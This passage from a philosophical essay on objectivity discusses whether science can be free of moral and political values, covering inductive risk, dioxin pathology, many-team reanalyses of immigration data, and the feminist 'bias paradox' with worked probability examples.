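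Other physicists would rather give up the assumption about distant events, which lets them keep objectivism. The paper therefore shows that keeping objectivism means giving up something else, not that objectivism is false. Even separate subjective worlds would have something in common. DeBrota and List compare them to a library with one book for each observer, where all the books share the chapters on facts that are the same for everyone. The distance from the church to the inn would presumably be in those chapters.

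### What the social critics need

If Williams is right, the absolute conception includes things like mass, charge and distance, but not weekends, property or reasonable suspicion. The head teacher can't use it to defend her calendar, since nothing in physics favours a day off on Sunday over one on Friday. Someone who believes in perspective-free facts can therefore accept almost everything Crenshaw and Minow say, because their complaints are about classrooms and courts.

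The critics would also gain little if Putnam or Giere were right, because Crenshaw's classroom would still be unfair because people notice only some of the perspectives in it. The people who count three objects and the people who count seven do not dominate one another. DeBrota and List's subjective worlds belong to individual observers, so two white male professors would each have their own. To show that a particular group's outlook is hidden, critics need evidence like the counts of article titles.

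Haraway's and Mignolo's boldest claims depend on this debate. If some descriptions have content that is free of any perspective, Haraway goes too far in saying that only a partial perspective can be objective, unless she means only that every observer has a body and a location. But she also wants faithful accounts of a real world, which puts her close to Giere.

Ashton reports an objection to Giere from the philosopher Kristina Rolin that matters more to the critics than the number of worlds. A mapmaker's choices don't move the hills, but a social scientist's choices may change what people tell her. If she asks servants whether they are content while their employer is in the room, they may all say yes, and any other researcher who interviewed them that way would record the same answer. Williams could treat such agreement in physics as a sign that investigators had found out how things are,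 but here it may only mean that all the researchers interviewed the servants in front of their employer.

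## Can research be free of moral and political values?

A researcher who wants honest answers from servants can send their employer out of the room, but she still has to decide how many complaints to hear before reporting that the household mistreats its staff. If one is enough, she may ruin a decent employer's name over a private grudge, but if she waits for ten, she may leave people in danger. Nothing the servants tell her will settle which mistake is worse, so it seems she can't reach a conclusion without a moral judgement.

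### What the ideal forbids

The value-free ideal is the view that moral, political and social values should not influence how scientists gather evidence and accept hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this ideal from the value-neutrality thesis, the claim that scientists can, at least in principle, do this work without making such value judgements. A person can hold either view without the other. She may think that some politics will always get into science but that scientists should keep out as much as they can. Or she may think that a toxicologist could ignore public health when examining slides, but that it would be wrong to do so.

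The ideal covers less of science than its name suggests. In 1917 the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished four stages at which values may enter research:

1. choosing a problem
2. gathering evidence about it
3. accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on that evidence
4. publishing and applying the results

Almost everyone agrees that values influence which problems scientists choose and how people use the results. Few people object to cancer getting more research than hiccups. The dispute is about the role of values in gathering evidence and accepting hypotheses. Some critics also doubt that these stages are separate. Philip Kitcher, for example, points out that researchers go through them many times and decide after each result whether the work is still worth pursuing.

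The value-free ideal allows scientists to rely on some values even when they accept hypotheses. They may prefer theories that are accurate, simple and consistent with what they already know. Philosophers call these cognitive values and usually treat them as signs that a theory is true. The ideal forbids contextual values, such as justice, profit or loyalty to a party. Its defenders can point to the Soviet biologist Nikolai Vavilov, who died in prison because his theory of inheritance clashed with the official ideology. The American philosopher Helen Longino doubts that the two kinds of value are so distinct. A preference for simple theories may, for instance, lead biologists to describe one standard body and treat all others as departures from it.

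### How sure is sure enough?

The best-known argument against value-free science comes from the American philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Critics had already argued that scientists choose their problems and have feelings like anyone else. Rudner thought these arguments were "utterly too frail", because a defender of value-free science could reply that the choice comes before the science starts and that a good scientist keeps her feelings out of it. He wanted to find a value judgement that even a perfect scientist would have to make.

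Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. So a scientist has to decide whether a hypothesis is probable enough to accept, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

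Rudner gave no formula, but we can derive one from the usual rule for rational choice, which is to pick the option with the lower expected loss. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, of the hypothesis that a drug is safe. Let c1 be the loss from accepting the hypothesis if it is false, and c2 the loss from rejecting it if it is true. We assume that correct decisions cause no loss.

Someone who accepts the hypothesis is wrong with probability 1 − p, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × c1. Someone who rejects it is wrong with probability p, so her expected cost is p × c2. Accepting is better when

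(1 − p) × c1 < p × c2

Adding p × c1 to both sides gives c1 < p × (c1 + c2), so she should accept only if

p > c1 / (c1 + c2)

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold is 0.9. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5.

Suppose two scientists, Asha and Ben, study the same trials of a drug and agree that there is a 0.7 probability that it is safe. Asha thinks releasing a harmful drug is nine times as bad as withholding a safe one. Ben thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, because these patients have no other treatment.

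| | Costs (c1 to c2) | Threshold | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of rejecting | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asha | 9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | Reject |
| Ben | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | Accept |

Neither has misread the evidence. Both reached 0.7 impartially, from the trials alone, but their verdicts differ because they fear different mistakes. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence "inductive risk".

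### Probabilities, conventions and hedges

A defender of the ideal can answer that Asha and Ben agree about the drug and disagree only about what to do. Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, concluded that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide how to act, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves.

Richard Jeffrey gave the example of a polio vaccine that a physician wants to give to children and a vet wants to give to pet monkeys. The scientist who tests a batch for live virus can't choose one threshold for accepting it that suits both. Suppose that accepting an unsafe batch is 999 times as bad as rejecting a safe one for the children, but only nine times as bad for the monkeys. The physician should then use the batch only if the probability that it is safe is above 0.999, and the vet only if it is above 0.9.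 If the probability is 0.99, the vet should use the batch and the physician should not. A scientist who announced only that she accepted or rejected the batch would mislead one of them, but if she reports the probability, each can work out the right decision.

Rudner had anticipated this move, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, so she still has to decide whether her evidence for that is good enough. Jeffrey replied that she needn't accept that hypothesis either. This seems right as far as it goes, because someone can be 70% sure that it will rain without accepting any theory about her own confidence. But Jeffrey admitted that his view had great difficulties. Nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to assign probabilities to hypotheses, and textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving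 their probability.

Isaac Levi, another American philosopher, defended the ideal differently in 1960, arguing that people who become scientists commit themselves to their profession's standards of inference. In many fields, researchers reject the hypothesis that a treatment has no effect if results at least as extreme as theirs would occur less than 5% of the time under that hypothesis. A researcher who follows this rule doesn't weigh lives against profits and can't relax the standard when she likes the conclusion, so Asha and Ben would have to give the same verdict.

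But people chose the 5% significance level, and Rudner quoted a statistics textbook which conceded that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. Levi's argument therefore frees the individual scientist from the value judgement by leaving it to her community, where it is harder to see. The 5% rule makes false alarms rare, but researchers with a small sample can easily miss a real harm. If officials treat "no significant effect" as "safe", the convention benefits the manufacturer at the expense of the people who drink the water, although the researchers who follow it have not taken sides.

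Gregor Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, proposed that scientists avoid the problem by stating their uncertainty and wording their findings carefully. He cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports use a fixed scale on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Betz's proposal is less demanding than Jeffrey's, since scientists can give a range or say that they don't know. A well-hedged claim can also be so secure that the risk of error hardly matters. For example, "Three of the 1,000 patients in this trial had seizures" is useful to a doctor and very unlikely to be wrong.

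Critics of Betz reply that the panel still has to choose a word. If the evidence is on the border between "likely" and "very likely", the stronger word may cause needless alarm and the weaker one needless delay. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers can't avoid value judgements because they must put their results in a form that policymakers can use. Scientists could always make a safer claim, such as "the drug may or may not be harmful", but it would be too vague to act on.

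### Rat livers

These defences work best if scientists first collect the evidence and only then have to worry about mistakes. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues that the worry starts much earlier. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Researchers gave three groups of rats different doses and kept a fourth group unexposed. After two years they killed the rats and made slides of their livers. Over the next fourteen years, three groups of experts examined the slides again and disagreed about how many of the rats had liver cancer.

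A pathologist examining slides from a dioxin study has to classify even the doubtful ones. If she tends to call them cancer, dioxin may look more dangerous than it is, and officials may impose needless rules on industry. If she tends to call them harmless, officials may leave people exposed. An industry-sponsored review in the 1990s made dioxin look less potent, and officials in Maine relied on it when they weakened the state's water-quality standards. So value judgements may already be in the raw data from which Jeffrey's scientist calculates her probability.

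Douglas thinks the pathologist should consider which mistake is worse, because we expect this of everyone else. We call a driver reckless if he ignores what might happen. Emergency doctors treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because they don't want to miss one who is. Courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go so that they rarely convict an innocent one. Douglas limits her claim to research that guides decisions, such as those about public policy. She allows that values may have little or no role where the uncertainty is tiny or where nobody could foresee the effects of a mistake.

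Douglas gives two reasons to doubt that the pathologist could record how unsure she is about each slide and carry that uncertainty through to the result. First, scientists often don't know the error rates. For example, researchers who study causes of death rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers to a degree nobody knows exactly. Second, any estimate of the uncertainty could itself be mistaken, so scientists would have to judge whether it was good enough, as Rudner said.

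The philosopher Robert Hudson also turns this regress against Rudner and Douglas. He argues that the case for values in science works only if some judgements are free of them. To weigh the two mistakes, the pathologist has to believe that dioxin in rivers reaches people and that regulations cost money. If she could accept these factual beliefs only after weighing the consequences of being wrong about them, she would need still more factual beliefs, and she could never start.

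The researcher can also count the doubtful slides as cancer, then count them as harmless, and publish both totals so that readers can see how much the result depends on her choice. This works well for one choice, but a study with twenty such choices has over a million possible combinations, and she may not notice that she has made some of the choices.

Douglas's proposal raises a worry that matters more to critics of neutral objectivity. The pathologist would act on her own values, or her profession's, and the people who drink the water didn't choose her. If most pathologists come from similar backgrounds, they may weigh jobs against health in much the same way without realising it. Douglas answers that scientists should discuss these judgements openly, which seems better than leaving them unspoken but doesn't settle who should make them.

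### What the evidence leaves open

A detective finds Jones's fingerprints on the murder weapon, a kitchen knife. The prints are strong evidence against him if she believes the knife came from the victim's kitchen, but very weak evidence if she believes it came from Jones's own kitchen, because he may have left them while cooking. The same prints support different conclusions under different background assumptions.

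The French physicist Pierre Duhem showed in 1906 that the same is true in physics. Astronomers who test Newton's laws against the movements of the planets must also make assumptions about the number of planets, their masses and how the atmosphere bends light. If a prediction fails, they can't tell from that alone whether Newton's laws or one of these assumptions is wrong.

Critics of the value-free ideal argue that values may decide which assumptions scientists make. Toxicologists usually give rats much higher doses than people receive, then have to estimate the risk at low doses. Suppose a dose of 100 units gives cancer to 10% of rats that would otherwise have stayed healthy. A toxicologist who assumes risk is proportional to dose will expect 1 unit to cause cancer in 0.1% of people. Another, who assumes doses below 10 units are harmless, will expect none. They would struggle to settle this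 with more rats, because even if the first is right, 1,000 rats given 1 unit would develop only one extra cancer on average. Douglas says scientists in such cases should consider both the evidence for each assumption and the seriousness of the errors it might lead to.

When the evidence doesn't settle a question, values don't always decide the answer. A toxicologist may assume that risk is proportional to dose because her teacher did, or because her software does. She can also look for other evidence, such as how dioxin acts on cells. So a gap in the evidence means that values could have influenced her conclusion, but it takes further evidence to show that they did.

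The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has offered a way to tell whether the influence of values on research is legitimate. In a 2004 essay on research into divorce, she argued that researchers may let values guide their questions, as long as those values don't drive them towards a conclusion fixed in advance. Researchers who think of divorce as a disaster may ask only what harm it did, so they can find a lot of harm or a little, but no benefit. Researchers who think that people sometimes gain from a divorce will ask about gains as well as losses, and the families can still answer that everything got worse.

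Anderson's test also applies to Asha and Ben. Their values set how much evidence they need, but not what the evidence is. If new trials raised the probability that the drug is safe to 0.95, both would accept it, and if the probability fell to 0.3, both would reject it. But a colleague who thought releasing a harmful drug was a million times worse than withholding a safe one would need a probability above 0.999999, which no realistic trial could provide. He would have made up his mind in advance, even though he uses the same formula as Asha and Ben.

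Values can also be part of the words researchers use. As Hilary Putnam pointed out, someone who calls a technology "dangerous" both describes it and warns against it. Researchers can often replace such a word with a measurement, such as the number of deaths per year. The philosopher John Dupré thinks this always loses some meaning, because we only used the word in the first place to talk about what matters to us. He may be right, but a reader who has the number of deaths can decide for herself whether to call the technology dangerous.

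### Seventy-three teams and one question

These arguments suggest that equally careful researchers could reach different conclusions from the same data. To find out how often this happens in one case, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 161 researchers in 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for government spending on social policies. All the teams had the same surveys from 31 countries, with questions on topics such as pensions, health care and jobs. Each team first reproduced an earlier study, then planned and ran its own analysis. Every researcher would be a co-author whatever the result, so nobody needed an exciting finding to publish.

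The 71 teams produced 1,253 estimates. A little over half did not differ significantly from zero, about a quarter suggested that immigration reduces support, and 16.9% suggested that it increases support. The teams also stated their conclusions in words, and some gave a separate conclusion for each of two ways of measuring immigration. Across these 89 conclusions, teams rejected the hypothesis that immigration reduces support in 54, supported it in 23, and judged that it could not be tested with these data in 12.

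Breznau and his colleagues then tried to explain the variation. They identified 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include, but these accounted for only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs accounted for at most 1.2%. Altogether, 95.2% remained unexplained. The researchers' views on immigration, which they had stated beforehand, had no statistically significant association with their results.

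This influential study's 95.2% figure is easy to misread. Engzell (2023) objected in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams had tested several hypotheses. Immigration might affect support for pensions and support for housing differently, and a good researcher would find that difference. He added that most estimates were close to zero, as in the earlier study the teams had reproduced, and that much of the variation was among estimates from the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023) reported in *Reply to Engzell* that differences between teams made up 11.2% of the total variation. They argued that this still matters because it was enough for the teams to reach different conclusions, which are what most readers remember.

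Engzell seems right that the study doesn't show social science to be arbitrary, since nearly nine-tenths of the variation came from researchers trying several models, as they routinely do. A similar earlier study supports this conclusion. Its 29 teams examined whether football referees were biased against players with darker skin, and their estimates ranged from slightly negative to strongly positive. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed*, argued that the teams had interpreted a vague question differently. In their reanalysis of the data with a precise question, the results varied only within a narrow range. A clear question therefore leaves much less room for values to influence the results, though values may still affect which question is chosen.

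### Do researchers find what they favour?

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalyzed the immigration data and reached a different conclusion about the effect of researchers' views. They argued that the first analysis had hidden this effect by adjusting for how each team designed its models. If a team's politics affects its results through the design it chooses, comparing only teams with the same design removes that effect. Similarly, comparing only people stuck in the same traffic would hide the delays that rain causes by slowing traffic.

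They sorted the teams by their answers to a question about whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. In the table, a positive estimate means that immigration increases support for social policies. The last column adjusts for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size.

| Team's view of immigration | Teams | Average estimate | Adjusted difference from moderate teams |
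| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Against | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | – |
| In favour | 31 | 0.014 | +0.027 |

The adjusted gap between the teams in favour and the teams against was 0.085 and statistically significant. About two-thirds of it came from five design choices, including which countries to include and whether to count the immigrants living in a country or the number arriving. The researchers had also rated each other's designs without knowing whose they were, and moderate teams scored highest.

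Borjas and Breznau called their analysis exploratory. The original experiment was not designed to test for political bias, and only nine teams were against immigration. Some researchers may have hidden anti-immigration views from the organisers. We cannot tell whether anyone steered towards a result on purpose, and researchers may have just stopped looking once they found one that made sense to them. People check surprising results more carefully, as physicists did after Millikan. In an experiment where a coding mistake distorted the results, people were almost 20% more likely to find it when the outcome was not what they expected.

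Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon challenged the finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the numbers but argued that the result depended on a coding error that effectively left out 80 estimates from four teams that didn't fit the pattern. When they included those teams, the effect was no longer significant. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, explains how the estimates could be left out. Adjusting for discipline means comparing each team with others in its category, and each of the four was alone in its category. According to the post, Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 versions of the analysis, and the effect was significant in only three. Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that there was no coding error and that the criticism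 did not warrant a correction.

Whoever is right about the coding, the evidence for political bias here is weak. The unadjusted gap is only 0.033, and the larger gap depends on how the researchers grouped the disciplines. It also isn't obvious which result a researcher who favours immigration would want. As a reader of the blog post observed, some libertarians favour immigration partly because they think it will reduce support for welfare spending. But the experiment doesn't show that researchers are unbiased, because an assumption shared by all the teams wouldn't show up as a difference between them, and the teams had no control over the hypothesis or most of the data.

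### Is the ideal worth keeping?

The philosopher Kevin Elliott argues that trying to free science from political and ethical values is a dangerous fantasy. In a reply, *Bias in science can and must be exposed*, the philosopher of science Jacob Stegenga defends value-free science as an ideal scientists should aim for, and thinks that science at its best achieves it. He grants that values influence scientists' questions, how they carry out research and the technologies that result. He also takes seriously the critics' points that methods leave room for choice, that scientists must decide how confident to sound, and that mistakes can hurt people. But he thinks scientists should base their results on evidence and logic, not on their preferences.

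Stegenga's examples are religious opposition to geology and evolution, Soviet agriculture under Trofim Lysenko, and drug companies that skew their research for profit. These are good reasons to condemn people who let their wishes decide what they believe. Anderson and Douglas would condemn them too, since Lysenko let politics decide his conclusions, not just how much evidence he needed. The examples support impartiality, which both sides want, but they don't show that a toxicologist should ignore the consequences of her mistakes.

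Stegenga's position is stronger on the question of what scientists should aim for. Even if nobody can remove every value from research, scientists may do better work by trying, just as a judge who will never be perfectly fair should still try to be. Dressel states this modest ideal in *Inductive risk*, writing that scientists should avoid significant value judgements "as much as possible" when they make genuinely scientific choices. Asha and Ben can and should follow this advice when they estimate the probability that the drug is safe.

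The advice to keep values out of research can backfire if scientists believe they have followed it. Most people notice other people's biases more readily than their own, and a scientist who thinks her work is value-free has no reason to search it for values. Rudner warned that scientists who make value judgements without noticing leave part of their method "scientifically out of control". He wanted them to be precise about which value judgements they had made and which others they might have made. A pathologist could write that she counted doubtful slides as cancer because she thought missing a cancer was worse than raising a false alarm. A reader who disagreed could then count those slides as non-cancerous.

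## If nobody is neutral, what makes a view biased?

Suppose the pathologist who examined the rats' livers takes Rudner's advice and publishes the value judgement behind her counts, and a chemical company replies that she is biased. If she answers that everyone is, including the company's own experts, the company can dismiss her complaints about its experts in the same way, and nobody else learns whose count to believe.

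The American philosopher Louise Antony named this difficulty the "bias paradox" in "Quine as Feminist", a 1993 essay in the same collection as Haslanger's. Feminist critics had argued that impartial knowledge is an impossible ideal because every inquirer's body, history and social position limit what she can learn. They had also argued that men's partiality had distorted history, economics and biology. Antony (2022) explains in *The Importance of Being Partial* that the two arguments seem to undermine each other, because if impartiality is a bad ideal, it is hard to say what was wrong with the men's partiality.

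Critics who say that all claims to neutrality must hide a perspective face a dilemma. If nobody can avoid partiality, then to call a view partial is only to say that a person holds it. If people can avoid it, then neutrality is possible, and the critics should ask for more of it. Critics who say only that some or most claims to neutrality hide a perspective avoid this problem, because they can compare those claims with the ones that don't.

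Engqvist (2020), in *The Bias Paradox*, sets out the problem for standpoint theory, which holds that oppressed people can come to see some things better by reflecting on their position. Standpoint theorists say that all knowledge depends on the knower's social circumstances, and that some standpoints are less distorted than others. It seems that a judge would need to stand outside all standpoints to know that one is less distorted. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, since some standpoints might be less distorted without anyone being able to know it. But a theory that tells us to trust certain standpoints isn't much use if we can't know which they are.

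### Is reason a local custom?

Nagel similarly argued in *The Last Word* (1997) that the most sweeping attacks on objectivity refute themselves. Suppose a critic argues that all reasoning is parochial, and that a "good argument" is only one that suits the habits of the group that accepts it. She wants us to agree because her argument is good, not because we share her habits. She is therefore treating at least one piece of reasoning as more than parochial, which contradicts her conclusion. If she replies that her own argument is parochial too, Nagel thinks she has given us no reason to accept it.

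Some people have come close to making this argument. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who reviewed the 1993 collection for The New York Review of Books, cites an article alleging that modus ponens was a male creation that oppressed women. Modus ponens is the rule that lets us infer Q from "if P, then Q" and "P". It's hard to make such a case without using the rule, as this argument does: "If men invented a rule to define who counts as rational, women should distrust it. Men invented this rule for that purpose. So women should distrust it."

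A. W. Moore is broadly sympathetic to Nagel, but in *One or Two Dogmas of Objectivism* he calls the self-refutation argument facile. He thinks a claim made from a point of view can still be supported by good reasons from that same point of view. He compares our point of view to our position in time, which we can't choose either. "The exam is tomorrow" is true only when said today, but a student would be foolish to ignore it for that reason.

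Moore also doubts that Nagel's argument applies to as much of our reasoning as Nagel hopes. Nobody can examine logic without using some logic, but it doesn't follow that every kind of reasoning we use is free of a point of view. For example, people may be unable to avoid moral reasoning even though each particular form of it belongs to some point of view. So Crenshaw's law professors couldn't use Nagel's argument to show that their way of analysing a slave's death has no perspective. It would show only that Crenshaw has to reason too, which she is unlikely to deny.

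Most feminist philosophers don't claim that all knowledge is gendered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, they don't regard "2+2=4" or "water quenches thirst" as gendered knowledge. The bias paradox is a more serious problem for them, because a critic of neutrality can accept all of logic and still be unable to say why one partial view is worse than another.

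### Two studies of the same monkeys

Engqvist gives an example of two scientists, both partial. Karl and Josephine want to know why rhesus monkeys mate more often when the females are ovulating. Karl assumes that males initiate mating, so he tries to discover how they can tell when females are ovulating. He watches monkeys for months and finds no support for his idea, but remains sure of it. Josephine, fed up with scientists who ignore the experiences of women and female animals, suggests that the females initiate mating, and she soon turns out to be right.

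We can make the example more exact with invented figures. Karl predicts that the female will make the first approach in 30% of matings, and Josephine predicts 70%. They agree on what counts as an approach, which matters because if Karl counted only mounting, the male would nearly always be first. They then watch 20 new matings, and the female approaches first in 14.

If Josephine's figure is right, each of those 14 matings was 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as probable as it would be on Karl's. Each of the other six was only 3/7 times as probable. If the matings are independent of each other, we can multiply these ratios:

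(7/3)¹⁴ × (3/7)⁶ = (7/3)⁸ ≈ 880

So the results are about 880 times as probable on Josephine's prediction as on Karl's. If Karl had started out favouring his own figure over hers by 99 to 1, then by probability theory he should multiply the odds in her favour, 1 to 99, by 880, and now think she is right by about 9 to 1. Twenty observations would be enough to overcome even this very strong starting bias. They could not overcome complete certainty, and Engqvist's Karl behaves as though he were completely certain.

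### Biases that pay their way

Antony answers the paradox by arguing that bias, in the sense of a leaning, isn't bad in itself. Any finite set of evidence fits many hypotheses, and people couldn't choose between them without being inclined to prefer some kinds to others. Children master a language by about the age of four from a limited sample of speech. Antony, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, thinks they can do this only because they are born with a bias towards certain kinds of grammar. Scientists likewise prefer simple theories to complicated ones. Someone who relied on the facts alone, without any such leanings, would end up knowing less than the rest of us.

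She argues that we can keep such biases because they "pay their way" by helping us to make successful predictions and theories. Josephine and Karl were both partial, but her assumption helped in this way, while his led him away from the truth. He therefore can't excuse himself by saying that everyone is partial.

Antony thinks good and bad biases come from the same inclinations, which can help in one environment and mislead in another. People readily accept that "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only a tiny fraction of ticks do, and this caution is useful on a country walk. The same reasoning becomes a prejudice when they apply it to a religious minority after a few of its members commit an atrocity. Axtell (2016), in *Objectivity Rehabilitated*, quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that whether a factor is biasing depends on the system in which it operates. A defence lawyer's open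 one-sidedness helps a court reach a fair verdict, but a judge who behaved the same way would make the trial unfair.

This is the most convincing reply to the paradox, but it works best where there is something to predict. A head teacher deciding whether the school should close on Sundays can't settle the question by observing 20 more Sundays.

It is also hard to tell in advance which biases will help inquiry. Nussbaum complained that the 1993 essay defined the task of separating legitimate interests from illegitimate ones without attempting it. Antony partly took up this task in her 2022 lecture, where she proposed that an inquiry is more objective the less the inquirers care about the outcome, so tobacco companies shouldn't fund research on smoking. But by this test Josephine may be less objective than a colleague who doesn't care what the females do, although her anger led her to the right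 hypothesis. Antony could answer that the anger helped Josephine think of the hypothesis but shouldn't influence how she counts the matings. Antony also wants inquirers with different interests, so that no single group controls the research. If every scientist in the field had been like Karl, perhaps nobody would have thought to count the females' approaches.

In *Reply to Louise Antony*, the philosopher Naomi Scheman (2013) disputes Antony's idea that we can work out which methods lead to truth before we deal with questions of politics. She has a point, since somebody had to give Josephine a job and a grant before she could test anything. But this kind of politics affects which studies scientists carry out. Once Josephine and Karl had agreed on what to count, her funding did not affect whether the females approached first in 14 matings or in six.

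### Relativism as a second god trick

Haraway rejects relativism as firmly as she rejects the view from nowhere. A relativist declines to rank views, and says that Karl has his truth and Josephine has hers. Haraway calls this "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". To declare two views equally good, a person has to compare them from a neutral position, which critics of neutrality said nobody could do. The relativist also claims to know how Karl's study compares with Josephine's without having looked at the results of either.

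Haraway adds that if all positions are equal, nobody has to answer for what they say. Nussbaum makes a practical objection to the view that arguments only reflect social forces. If that were true, the weaker side would always lose, so the weak have the most to gain when reasons count for more than force.

Haraway is much less clear about how to choose between views. She says that "not just any partial perspective will do", and that we should look for perspectives that promise knowledge useful for building a world with less domination. Josephine's study would fit this description before she had watched any monkeys. If the males had approached first in 14 of the 20 matings, Josephine would have been wrong, but Haraway's preference would still have favoured her study. Haraway does say that hope must be joined to the "severe check" of sustained criticism, so she would presumably accept the result.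 She would then be choosing between the studies as Antony does, by how well they fit what the monkeys do.

### Standards that are local but not arbitrary

Ashton, unlike Haraway, is happy to be called a relativist. She thinks people often mistake relativism for the view that all perspectives are equally good, which Giere called "silly relativism".

Ashton's own version of relativism consists of three claims. A belief is justified only relative to some system of standards, there is more than one such system, and nobody can rank the systems from a position outside all of them. These claims don't imply that all systems are equally good, because judging them equal would also require a position outside all of them. Ashton defends relativism with the same point that Haraway raises against it. Someone who holds a particular set of standards can still use them to judge other systems better or worse.

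A critic may complain that such a judgement is "merely" relative. Ashton replies that "merely" assumes there is a better kind of justification, which a relativist denies. Her reply resembles Moore's, and it is a good answer to the charge of self-refutation because she can consistently say that her theory is justified by the standards of the people she is addressing.

Ashton's relativism can explain why Josephine's account of the monkeys is better than Karl's, because both think that a good account should predict what the monkeys do next, and hers does this better. Relativism has more difficulty when people don't share a standard. If Karl said that the founder of his field had settled the question and that no count of matings could overrule him, Ashton could say that Karl was unjustified by our standards, but not that he was unjustified, full stop. She admits that this will disappoint some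 readers. Her commentator Aidan McGlynn argued that cases where a feminist perspective led to scientific progress seem to show that some perspectives are better without qualification. Ashton thinks she can explain such progress in relativist terms, but it is natural to side with McGlynn here, since the females would have kept approaching first whatever standards Karl adopted.

Kristina Rolin also thinks standards are local, and her solution to the paradox is contextualism, the view that the standards for justifying a belief depend on the context. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, she holds that people in any discussion take some beliefs for granted and judge the others by them. Anyone who faces a serious challenge to a belief has to defend it or change it. Karl does neither, so he is not justified. Rolin can therefore criticise him without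 claiming to stand outside every context.

Engqvist objects that this makes justification depend entirely on who is in the discussion. In a laboratory full of people like Karl, nobody would challenge him, so his belief would be justified. Engqvist instead distinguishes two kinds of justification. A belief is subjectively justified if it fits with the person's other beliefs, which depend on her social circumstances. It is objectively justified if, in addition, her grounds make it likely to be true. Karl's belief fits with everything else he thinks about males, but his grounds are bad. So all knowledge can depend on social circumstances, while some people's circumstances give them better grounds than other people's do.

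This removes the contradiction but not the practical problem. Karl and Josephine each feel justified, and they can't use Engqvist's distinction to determine which of them has the better grounds, so they still have to watch the monkeys to find out.

### What if the fault is hiding it?

A conjuror can entertain an audience with a bent coin that lands heads more often than tails. If he bets with the same coin against people who think it's fair, he cheats them. Antony uses this example to show that a bias can be harmless in one setting and wrong in another. The example also suggests another way out of the paradox, which is that critics object to people hiding their partiality, not to partiality itself.

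This reply is consistent with the claim that nobody is neutral. A critic can say, "We are both partial, but you told everyone you weren't." It also fits many of the critics' complaints, including those about the head teacher who said her calendar took no account of religion and the claims Haraway called irresponsible.

But Antony points out that this reply shows only that men were wrong about themselves. It doesn't explain how their partiality could have distorted what they found in history or biology. Axtell reports a similar objection, that people can acknowledge their perspective openly and still be sexist. Sandra Harding's ideal of "strong objectivity" goes beyond acknowledgment by requiring researchers to examine their own values critically.

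Disclosure alone doesn't tell us which monkey study is better. Suppose Karl opens his article by stating that he assumes males take the initiative, and Josephine doesn't mention her own assumptions. If hiding a bias were the only fault, we would have to criticise Josephine and prefer Karl's study, even though it predicts the monkeys' behaviour much worse, and if both disclosed everything, we would have no reason to prefer either study. So hiding a bias is a separate fault from being misled by it. Disclosure still helps readers, because someone who knows that a coin is bent can refuse the bet or ask for better odds. Similarly, someone who knows what Karl assumed can look for matings that he might have misread.

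### What the paradox leaves standing

The paradox makes it hard to claim that neutrality is worthless. We could tell that Josephine's study was better because she and Karl agreed on what to count before they looked, so the test favoured neither of them in advance. People with particular interests still chose the species and the question, and another scientist might have wanted to know something else, so the test wasn't a view from nowhere. But it was neutral between the two predictions, which was all Karl and Josephine needed. A critic who rejected even this much neutrality could no longer say that Karl's bias misled him.

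Despite the paradox, we can still criticize particular people who claim to be neutral and aren't. If two scales give different weights for the same bag of flour, a shopper knows at least one is wrong, even without owning a perfect scale. Similarly, even if no editor is perfectly neutral, anyone can see that the law review's editors weren't being neutral when they cut Patricia Williams's race from her story, because the cuts let readers take her for white.

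Nussbaum describes a case in which women made good use of this point. Senior men at Brown University denied tenure to the anthropologist Louise Lamphere on the grounds that her work, which concentrated on women, was theoretically weak. The women who brought a class action against the university argued that her work was not weak by objective criteria, rather than that "weak" was only a male standard. They relied above all on the judgement of outside experts. The university settled, and gave tenure to Lamphere and two other women. The settlement did not prove the women right, but the case shows that people can appeal to objective standards when they accuse an institution of false objectivity.

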